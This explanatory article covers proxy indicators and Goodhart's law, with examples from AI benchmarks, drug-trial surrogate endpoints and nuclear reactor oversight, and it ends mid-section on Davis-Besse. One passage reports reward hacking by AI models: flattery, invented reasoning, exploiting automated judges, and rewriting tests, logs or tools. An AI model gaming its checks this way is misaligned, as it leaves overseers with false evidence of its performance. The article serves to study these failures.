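# Proxy indicators for AI capabilities and harms that cannot be observed directly, and how they are gamed

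## Hidden quantities, proxy indicators and Goodhart's law

A proxy indicator is an observable measure that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly. Doctors use blood pressure to estimate the risk of stroke, and central banks in the 1970s used the quantity of money to forecast inflation. For artificial intelligence (AI), the usual indicators are the computing power used to train a model, the model's test scores, surveys of the people who work with it, and counts of reported incidents. People use these indicators to infer hidden quantities, such as how capable a model is, how dangerous it is, and how many people have been harmed.

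Proxy indicators often work well until somebody has a reason to manipulate them. Once a licence, a budget or a reputation depends on a number, changing the number may be easier than changing the quantity it stands for. Gaming an indicator means raising or lowering it without a corresponding change in the hidden quantity. AI developers have reasons to do both, since they would like high scores for programming and low scores for helping with weapons. Near a threshold, the value at which a rule or safeguard takes effect, even a small distortion can decide whether that rule or safeguard applies.

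### Capability, risk and harm

A capability is a disposition that shows only in particular tasks, under particular instructions and with particular tools, so a model may fail a test just because the tester prompted it badly. Success is ambiguous too. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics*, a company preprint, that a correct answer can come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern or coincidence, and that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

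Risk is even harder to observe, because it concerns events that mostly have not happened. Safety engineers treat it as a combination of likelihood and severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard tests with a common scoring rule) and found that 79 percent mainly or only report pass rates, while just 36 distinguish between levels of severity. The paper also shows that similar pass rates can go with very different exposure in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones, but hateful requests are almost three times as common in real conversations. Multiplying the share of requests that gets through by how often people make them gives about 11 self-harm answers per million queries and nearly 70 hateful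 ones. Even these figures measure exposure rather than harm, and Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Harm that has already occurred can in principle be counted, but victims may not know that an AI system played a part, and many who do know never report it. The size of the harm also depends on what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe.

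### Causes, effects and the quality of an indicator

A test score is an effect of capability, while training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is one of its causes. A score can be raised without raising capability, just as a match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the house. Adding compute does raise capability, as burning more fuel warms a house, but compute becomes a poor guide to capability when training methods grow more efficient, much as a fuel bill becomes a poor guide to warmth once the owner has put in insulation.

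The two kinds of indicator therefore fail for different reasons. A test score is misleading when something other than capability affects it, such as a leaked answer key. Compute becomes unreliable when the other causes of capability change. If better training methods produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, a developer can stay below a compute threshold and still build a model with the capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

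Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading an indicator as a measure of the hidden quantity. It depends on what the indicator is used for, so the same chemistry exam may be good evidence of what candidates know about chemistry and poor evidence of whether they can run a laboratory. An indicator can also lose validity without changing, as an exam does once the candidates have seen the questions. Reliability is consistency over repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that shows three kilos too much every morning is reliable, even though its readings are inaccurate.

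Proxies also differ in timing. A leading indicator moves before the outcome of interest, while a lagging indicator, such as a count of injuries, moves after it. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that growth in Britain's money supply surged and fell back in the early 1970s before inflation did the same. Leading indicators appeal to policymakers because they leave time to act, and Goodhart formulated his law after policymakers acted on one.

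### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, which in 1970 published his estimates of the demand for money, meaning how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending in 1971, reasoning that interest rates alone could control the money supply. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, and broad money (a definition that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart's equation for broad money failed within a couple of years. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working. Goodhart saw the same pattern in other countries, where the equation for the central bank's preferred definition of money almost always broke down worst.

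Goodhart turned the observation into a joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. He said Goodhart's law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry he wrote in the first person, calls this a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The evidence was indeed thin. An oil shock and a property boom disturbed those years, and critics blamed loose monetary policy for the British failure, but neither explanation easily accounts for why the chosen measures did worst.

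Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, not chance correlations, and that these regularities hold only under the institutions of the period that produced the data. The demand for money had been stable under lending controls, and the Bank relied on that stability when it removed the controls. At about the same time, the economist Robert Lucas made a related and more rigorous argument that people adapt when policy changes, so relationships from before the change are a bad guide to what follows it.

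The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law for social statistics, also in the 1970s. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law does not include this second effect, the damage to the process being measured. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam makes the exam a worse measure, and may also teach them less.

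The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 article about audit in British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with an earlier reformulation and Strathern with popularizing the idea. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described a tendency. The mathematics below supports his version, since under some conditions a measure remains good after it becomes a target.

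### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four mechanisms, which often occur together. They consider a regulator who has a true goal but can see only a metric, and who acts on that metric.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Choosing whatever scores highest also selects for luck, so the winners are on average worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since ordinary statistics can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both claims are right, because a statistician can lower the estimate of how good the tallest player is, but that correction does not reveal which shorter player was better.

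Extremal failure occurs when selection on a proxy reaches a range where its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may track storm damage well up to its design limit but read too low beyond it, so anyone who extrapolates from moderate winds will misjudge a hurricane. Even with a perfect instrument, a simplified formula can cause the same error if the terms it omits are negligible in ordinary conditions but large in extreme ones. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range show no sign of it.

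In causal failure, somebody intervenes on the metric, or on something that feeds it, and the change has no effect on the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, and a grader has learned to favour length. The grader will work tolerably on a random set of answers. But, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, selecting hard for high grades makes the answers longer without making them better. A regulator can cause such a failure even with a perfect understanding of the system. For example, enough windmills in one place slow the wind that justified building them.

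Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. That party may act because it knows which metric the regulator will use, which is the case closest to Campbell's law. Or the regulator may create the motive by paying for results. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the authorities offered a bounty on dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

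*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional failure is not what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically correct, since the banks Goodhart described changed their behaviour, whereas regressional failure comes from random error. Regressional and adversarial failures still need different remedies, because more careful measurement reduces random error, but an opponent may adapt to the new measurement.

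### A worked example

Suppose a measure M equals the true value T plus an error E, where T and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate scores M = 3, which about one candidate in sixty exceeds. What value of T should we expect for this candidate?

If a candidate scores 3, the expected value of T is 1.5, because true value (T) and luck (E) vary equally and so each accounts for half of a high score on average. In general, the expected T is the score multiplied by Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), a ratio that test theory calls reliability and that equals one half here. The chance that the candidate's T is 3 or more is less than 2 percent. Repeating the test helps, because the average of four tests with independent errors has one quarter of the error variance of a single test. An average of 3 then implies an expected T of 2.4.

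The equation M = T + E assumes no gaming. With gaming, it becomes M = T + E + g, where g is the gaming term and can differ between candidates.

| Candidate | True value T | Error E | Score without gaming | Gaming g | Score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Without gaming, the candidates rank A, B, C, which matches their true value. With gaming, they rank B, C, A, so the weakest candidate beats the strongest. A threshold of 2.5, which none of the three would have reached without gaming, now admits B and C but not A. If gaming had raised all three scores by 1.5, the order would have stayed correct, but A and B would have wrongly passed the threshold. Uniform inflation is a much smaller problem for a ranking than for a rule with a fixed cut-off.

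Repeating the test no longer makes the estimate accurate, because g does not average out when the candidate games every test in the same way. Knowing that gaming occurs does not help much either. Suppose g follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, independent of everything else. An observer who knows this and sees M = 3 should expect T to be 0.67, less than half the earlier figure.

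Gaming usually depends on merit, however, because weak candidates have more to gain from it. In the extreme case, everyone makes up exactly what they lack, so g = 1 − T. Then M = 1 + E, and the score contains no information about T. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate the expected true value by multiplying the score by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of everything else in the score, and c is the covariance of the two. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1, the result is zero. Their lemma assumes that the true value varies more than the rest of the score, and under that assumption a negative covariance raises the expected true value of high scorers. The effect reverses when large-scale gaming makes the rest of the score vary more than the true value.

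### Why the shape of the error matters

In the example with normal errors, stricter selection always finds better candidates on average. A score of 6 implies an expected T of 3, and a score of 10 implies an expected T of 5. This result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

Suppose that a grading fault adds 10 points to one score in a thousand. Among candidates who score above 3, only about 6 percent got there because of the fault, and the average true value is about 1.7. If the threshold is raised to 8, almost everyone who passes does so because of the fault, since the chance of scoring above 8 without it is less than one in a hundred million. The average true value of those who pass is then about 0.1, barely better than that of the average candidate.

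A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors remain relatively likely when the error in a proxy has this kind of distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses scores that are the sum of a true value and an independent error. It proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

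Majka and El-Mhamdi turned these outcomes into definitions in 2025, according to what happens as selection on the measure becomes more and more extreme.

| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection | A setting that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative among top scorers, and the true value rises to its maximum | Heavy-tailed true value, thin-tailed error, independent |
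| Benign | The correlation among top scorers fades to zero, yet the true value still rises to its maximum | Normal true value and normal error |
| Weak | The true value stays below some ceiling short of its maximum | Thin-tailed true value, heavy-tailed error, independent |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed true value, and a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true value is small |

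Before gaming, the worked example belongs in the benign row. For the strong row, Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a single case in which large errors go together with low true values. This proves that the outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Counterintuitively, a thinner tail on the error made the true value fall faster in that construction, so tail shape alone does not determine the outcome when error and true value are linked.

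A year earlier, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) used "strong" differently, for cases where measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The paper finds this when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal first rises, then drops sharply. The paper derives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can already do harm. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any social or educational indicator could reach. These limits apply to power-law errors, and there is no comparable limit for normally distributed errors.

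El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, high enough for the estimate to pass as a good indicator in most fields. Yet the version with the highest estimated satisfaction delivered a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available version would have delivered 56,539. The simulation is a toy, and they call it suggestive rather than compelling.

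There is a little evidence about which kind of error real AI indicators have. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, programs that score a language model's answers as a substitute for human raters, and found score distributions mostly consistent with thin tails. They also warn that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, although their more hopeful theorem requires independence. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which pushing a proxy turns harmful, and conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. That conclusion depends on further premises about how AI agents behave, but the narrower point applies to any indicator. We cannot tell from an indicator's good record under light pressure how much pressure it can take before it fails. Gaming increases the risk,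 because a candidate with the answer key can add almost any number of points to a score, much as the grading fault does.

### Three parties who can distort an indicator

The gaming term has three possible sources. The most familiar is the organisation being judged, such as a school, hospital or AI company. It can train for the test, choose which results to publish, or redefine what counts as a case. Goodhart's bankers are also an example of this source, although they were not trying to mislead anyone, only competing for deposits under new rules.

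With AI, the system being tested can also distort the measure. Developers train language models partly with a reward, a number that stands in for what they want, and training reinforces whatever earned a high number. A model's score may therefore depend on what it has learned about graders, even without any intent to game them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of such exploitation. From lowest to highest, they are producing surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery; inventing reasoning that leads to an acceptable final answer; exploiting the biases of an automated judge; and interfering with the tests, logs or tools themselves. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial failure aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that its results might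 not hold for stronger models. The 2026 survey, however, counts rewriting tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking in coding agents.

The third party is the body that measures. Authorities that set a target often want to show that it has succeeded, and *Goodhart's law* notes that they may change their own conduct to do so, or ignore manipulation by the organisations they regulate. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher who alters grades differently depending on the teacher's role. A teacher who relies on the grades to judge learning has made their own measure useless, whereas one whose school will be judged by the grades is gaming a measure that others use. AI companies are often in both positions, since they run many of the tests by which customers and governments judge their models. An outside evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model is in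 a better position, but it too has something to lose from an unwelcome result.

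## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

A proxy can mislead even when nobody tries to distort it, and some of the best-documented cases come from drug trials. Medicine also has the most developed methods for testing whether a proxy can replace an outcome. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives", a definition that *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) takes from the regulator Robert Temple. For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks, and tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for survival with cancer.

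Trials use surrogates because the outcomes that matter to patients are often rare or slow to appear. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. Detecting an effect on symptoms or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men. The researchers needed only about a third as many because they counted cancers found in biopsies instead. But about 30 percent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer without symptoms, and fewer than 3 percent develop a fatal one. A drug could therefore prevent many of the cancers found in biopsies without preventing any deaths.

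### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with these irregular beats are almost four times as likely to die of heart complications, so cardiologists expected that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had yet tested whether the drugs saved lives.

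The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to settle the matter. The trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to a copy of its registry record on Veeva. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first took the drugs openly. The investigators kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. This design favoured the drugs because it admitted only people whose surrogate measure had already improved.

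The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. The final count covered an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. If they had made no difference, a gap this large in arrhythmic deaths would occur by chance in only about four in ten thousand trials. Non-fatal complications were equally common in both groups, so a trial that did not count deaths would probably have missed the danger. The comparison of moricizine with placebo continued until 1991 and showed that moricizine also increased deaths.

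Nobody gamed this proxy. The counts of extra beats were accurate, and the drugs did suppress them. The drugs must have also affected survival in a way that the counts did not measure, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart, although the investigators could not identify the mechanism. Commercial interests did play a part in the drugs' wider history. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Holman's argument that this history is an instance of massive sponsorship bias. Such bias may help explain why so many people took untested drugs, but it cannot explain why patients on them died more often than patients on placebo.

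### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the two drugs were stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice formally defined a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* as a variable for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the true outcome. He then looked for conditions that researchers could check. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) list them as four criteria in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let P(T | S) be the distribution of T among patients with a given value of S.

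1. Treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. Treatment affects the true outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. The surrogate captures the full effect of treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

A surrogate captures a treatment's full effect if, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The arrhythmia drugs met the other three criteria, since they reduced extra beats, they changed the death rate, and extra beats predicted death. But if extra beats had captured the drugs' full effect, the treated patients should have died less often than the others.

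A simple linear model shows where the prediction goes wrong:

T = μ + β_S·Z + γ·S + error

Here μ is a constant, γ is the change in the outcome for each unit of the surrogate, and β_S is the effect of treatment that bypasses the surrogate. If treatment changes the surrogate by α, its total effect on the outcome is β = β_S + γα. The surrogate captures the full effect only if β_S is zero. Suppose, using invented numbers that roughly match the trial, that a drug removes eight extra beats an hour (α = −8) and that each extra beat an hour adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk of death (γ = 0.25). Removing the beats then lowers the risk by 2 points. If the drug also raises the risk by 7 points in some other way (β_S = 7), the total effect is an increase of 5 points. Researchers who measured only the beats would expect two fewer deaths per hundred patients, but there would be five more.

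Showing that β_S is zero is hard because a trial that finds no significant remaining effect may have been too small to detect one. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the share of the treatment effect that goes through the surrogate, (β − β_S) / β. In the invented example, this share is (5 − 7) / 5, or minus 40 percent. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the "proportion explained" is not really a proportion, and that it becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero. They also construct a case in which the surrogate and the treatment together predict the outcome exactly even though full capture fails, so the criterion can reject a useful surrogate.

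Defining the surrogate can also be difficult. Prentice considers using "advanced breast cancer" in place of deaths to evaluate screening programmes. The definition must be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but strict enough that women with one face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

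A surrogate that passes the test is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints in general. In one large prevention trial, improvements in blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits had not brought the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

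### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call the arrhythmia result an example of the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the paradox as a treatment improving the surrogate but worsening the outcome, even though a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead in this way, each about a different cause of the paradox.

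A surrogate can mislead when a drug has a harmful effect that bypasses it, as in the example above. It can also mislead because of confounding, when something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose fever accompanies severe infections but also helps the body fight them. Feverish patients would die more often, but a drug that lowered their temperature could still increase deaths.

The paradox can also arise when a treatment improves the surrogate in patients whose outcomes don't depend on it but worsens it in others. In a hypothetical trial of 100 patients, a blood reading has no effect on survival for 80 of them, while higher readings are dangerous for the other 20. A drug lowers the reading by 10 units in the 80 and raises it by 5 in the 20. The average reading falls by 7 units, which looks like an improvement, but the drug's only effect on survival is to reduce it among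 the 20.

Fleming and DeMets give an example in which the benefit of lowering cholesterol depended on the treatment. Across 50 trials of diets and older drugs, cholesterol fell by an average of 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total deaths by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, cholesterol fell by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. Cholesterol fell in both cases, so a doctor who relied on it alone could not have told which treatments saved lives.

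### Comparing effects across many trials

Because a single trial reveals so little about a surrogate, statisticians now prefer to combine many. For each trial i, they estimate the effect of treatment on the surrogate, α_i, and on the true outcome, β_i. They then fit a line through the results. Leaving out a term for differences between the trials' patients, the equation is:

β_i = θ₀ + θ₁·α_i + error_i

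The trial-level R² measures how closely the trials follow this line, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (exact prediction). When R² is high, researchers can estimate a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, with a margin of error. If the constant θ₀ is not zero, treatments that leave the surrogate unchanged still tend to affect the outcome.

Molenberghs and colleagues distinguish this from the individual-level R², which measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients within a trial, after adjusting for treatment. The two can differ widely. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a surrogate can predict which patients will survive even though improving it does not improve survival, for example when a drug's lethal side effects grow in step with its benefits.

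This approach grades surrogates instead of passing or failing them, and it can use trials that found no significant effect. But it needs many past trials that resemble the new trial and measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Such trials are scarcest for drugs that work in a new way, for which a quick answer would be most valuable.

### HIV viral load

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, proved to be a good surrogate. This was still uncertain in 1996, when Fleming and DeMets warned that the new protease inhibitors reduced the virus substantially but only briefly, which might not be enough to help patients. An older surrogate, the count of the CD4 immune cells that HIV destroys, had already failed to capture the full effect of treatment on patients' health in several trials.

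Combinations of drugs then suppressed the virus for years, and patients whose viral load stayed low developed AIDS much less often and lived longer. The FDA came to accept lasting suppression as grounds for full approval of HIV drugs. Viral load has an advantage over extra heartbeats because the virus causes the disease, so any drug that stops it from multiplying acts on the main path to illness. But viral load does not measure a drug's side effects, so trials have to monitor those separately.

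### Tumour shrinkage and accelerated approval

The HIV epidemic also led the FDA to create accelerated approval in 1992. Under this programme, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a legal phrase cited in Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025). The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Fortune (2024) reports that 85 percent of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs.

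A 2022 law lets the FDA require that this trial be underway before it approves the drug. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 explains what "underway" means. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the agency may in some cases require that all patients have enrolled, and may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

Tumour shrinkage is among the most disputed surrogates in this programme. Prentice explained in 1989 that it might fail because a treatment can be toxic or can act differently on cancer elsewhere in the body. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a recent case. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for patients whose cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours in some of them. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca, a lower dose of it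 with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy.

The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. The survival figures come from the manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, and had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Zepzelca alone caused severe side effects in fewer patients (35 percent, against 64 percent on chemotherapy), but that benefit was not the reason for its approval.

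*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) followed all 166 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer uses from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61 percent to full approval, 18 percent had been withdrawn, and 20 percent were still awaiting a decision. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

Full approval does not necessarily mean that patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* looked at 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent of them to full approval, but only 43 percent had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) examined 90 uses and found evidence of longer survival for 30 percent, no such evidence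 for 33 percent, and an unknown effect for 37 percent. Drugs can get full approval without showing these benefits partly because most confirmatory trials also use surrogates, many of them unvalidated, as a researcher told Healio in *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

A drug can work even if no trial has shown that it prolongs survival. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* gives the example of Gleevec, which turned chronic myelogenous leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. Gleevec received full approval based on progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. Nobody has run a randomised trial designed to detect a gain in overall survival, and few people would now want to. This argument is persuasive for a drug with such a large effect,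 but weaker for drugs whose benefits are so modest that only a randomised trial could detect them.

Better treatment also makes survival harder to use as an endpoint. Patients newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, now live for a median of seven to ten years. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance that would allow accelerated approval of myeloma drugs when sensitive tests find fewer than one cancer cell in 100,000 normal cells. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*, the agency's advisers had backed this measure after two groups combined data from many trials and linked it to progression-free survival. Molenberghs and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence, but progression-free survival is itself a surrogate.

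Accelerated approval also brings back a motive for distortion, because a company already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) examines records showing that many of the studies the FDA ordered after approving drugs and devices are behind schedule or overdue. Delay alone does not prove that a company is stalling, since patients may be reluctant to join a trial of a drug they can already get.

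## Nuclear plant safety indicators and hospital waiting-time targets

Power plants and hospitals, unlike drugs, can change their behaviour because a regulator is measuring them. Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded commercial reactors partly on numbers that their operators report. In 2001 the government began grading England's National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and ambulance services in a similar way. In both systems, crossing a published threshold has consequences for the organisation.

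### How the NRC grades a reactor

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to judge each plant's risk by counting them, so it tracks more frequent signs of trouble. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, operators report every quarter on indicators including emergency shutdowns, failures of safety equipment, leaks of cooling water, radiation exposure and emergency drills. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* counts 17 indicators in seven areas. The NRC gives each indicator a colour and publishes the results, except for details about security.

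NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency set the limit between green and white. The NRC looked at the worst value each plant had recorded and chose a limit that about 95 percent of plants would have met. It rejected a limit based on the average and spread of the values because a few very bad plants would have made that limit more lenient.

Engineers set the higher limits using risk models, which combine the chances of equipment failures and human errors into an expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. They worsened the indicator in the model until that frequency rose by a set amount. The NRC could not link some indicators to risk in this way, so those have no yellow or red band.

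| Colour | How the NRC set the lower limit of the band | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours | Shutdowns needed in a year of continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No lower limit | 3 or fewer | 0 to 3 |
| White | About 95 percent of plants had stayed below it | More than 3 | 4 |
| Yellow | One extra case of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years | More than 6 | 8 |
| Red | One extra case per 10,000 reactor-years | More than 25 | 32 |

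A plant whose results are all green gets only routine inspections. A white result can lead to an extra inspection to check that the operator has found and corrected the cause. Worse results lead to stronger action, up to an order or the suspension of the operating licence. Red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin, although the NRC set the limit for red so that some margin would remain before the public faced undue risk.

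The NRC supplements the operators' numbers with its own inspections. According to NRC's *ROP Framework*, routine inspections cover areas that the indicators miss, check the accuracy of the reported data, and review how well operators find and fix their own problems. Inspectors based at each plant do part of this work. The NRC also colour-codes the inspection findings and combines them with the indicators to choose among five levels of response.

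### Unplanned shutdowns

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, and a reactor is critical while it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

The figure of 7,000 hours represents a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. A reactor that runs for all 8,760 hours of a year and has three scrams scores 2.4, which is green. A fourth scram raises the score to 3.2, which is white. Three scrams exceed the limit only if the reactor was critical for fewer than 7,000 hours. At 6,500 hours, for example, three scrams also score 3.2. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports a similar case at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which the NRC moved to closer oversight after three scrams in 2020, when the reactor ran for fewer hours than usual.

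With such small counts, chance strongly affects a reactor's rating. Suppose that scrams occur independently, and that a typical reactor averages one in a year of continuous running while a worse one averages two. About 2 percent of typical reactors would then turn white in a given year by chance, and the worse reactor would have about an 86 percent chance of staying green.

The indicator includes scrams that operators trigger by hand. Some industry representatives warned that this could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should, which would be the kind of damage to the measured process that Campbell described. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original, because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams.

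To stay green on emergency drills, a plant's staff must get at least 90 percent of certain decisions right, such as how serious an emergency is and whom to notify. The NRC realised that a plant could achieve this by repeatedly rehearsing one small team, so it added a second indicator that requires at least 80 percent of key emergency staff to take part in drills. A plant with a falling score can still schedule extra drills to dilute its failures. The NRC considered limiting how many drills would count, but decided that it wanted plants to practise more. Extra drills don't count as gaming if they improve the staff's skills as well as the score.

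### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways because the steel around it was gone. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten a hole of 20 to 30 square inches through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

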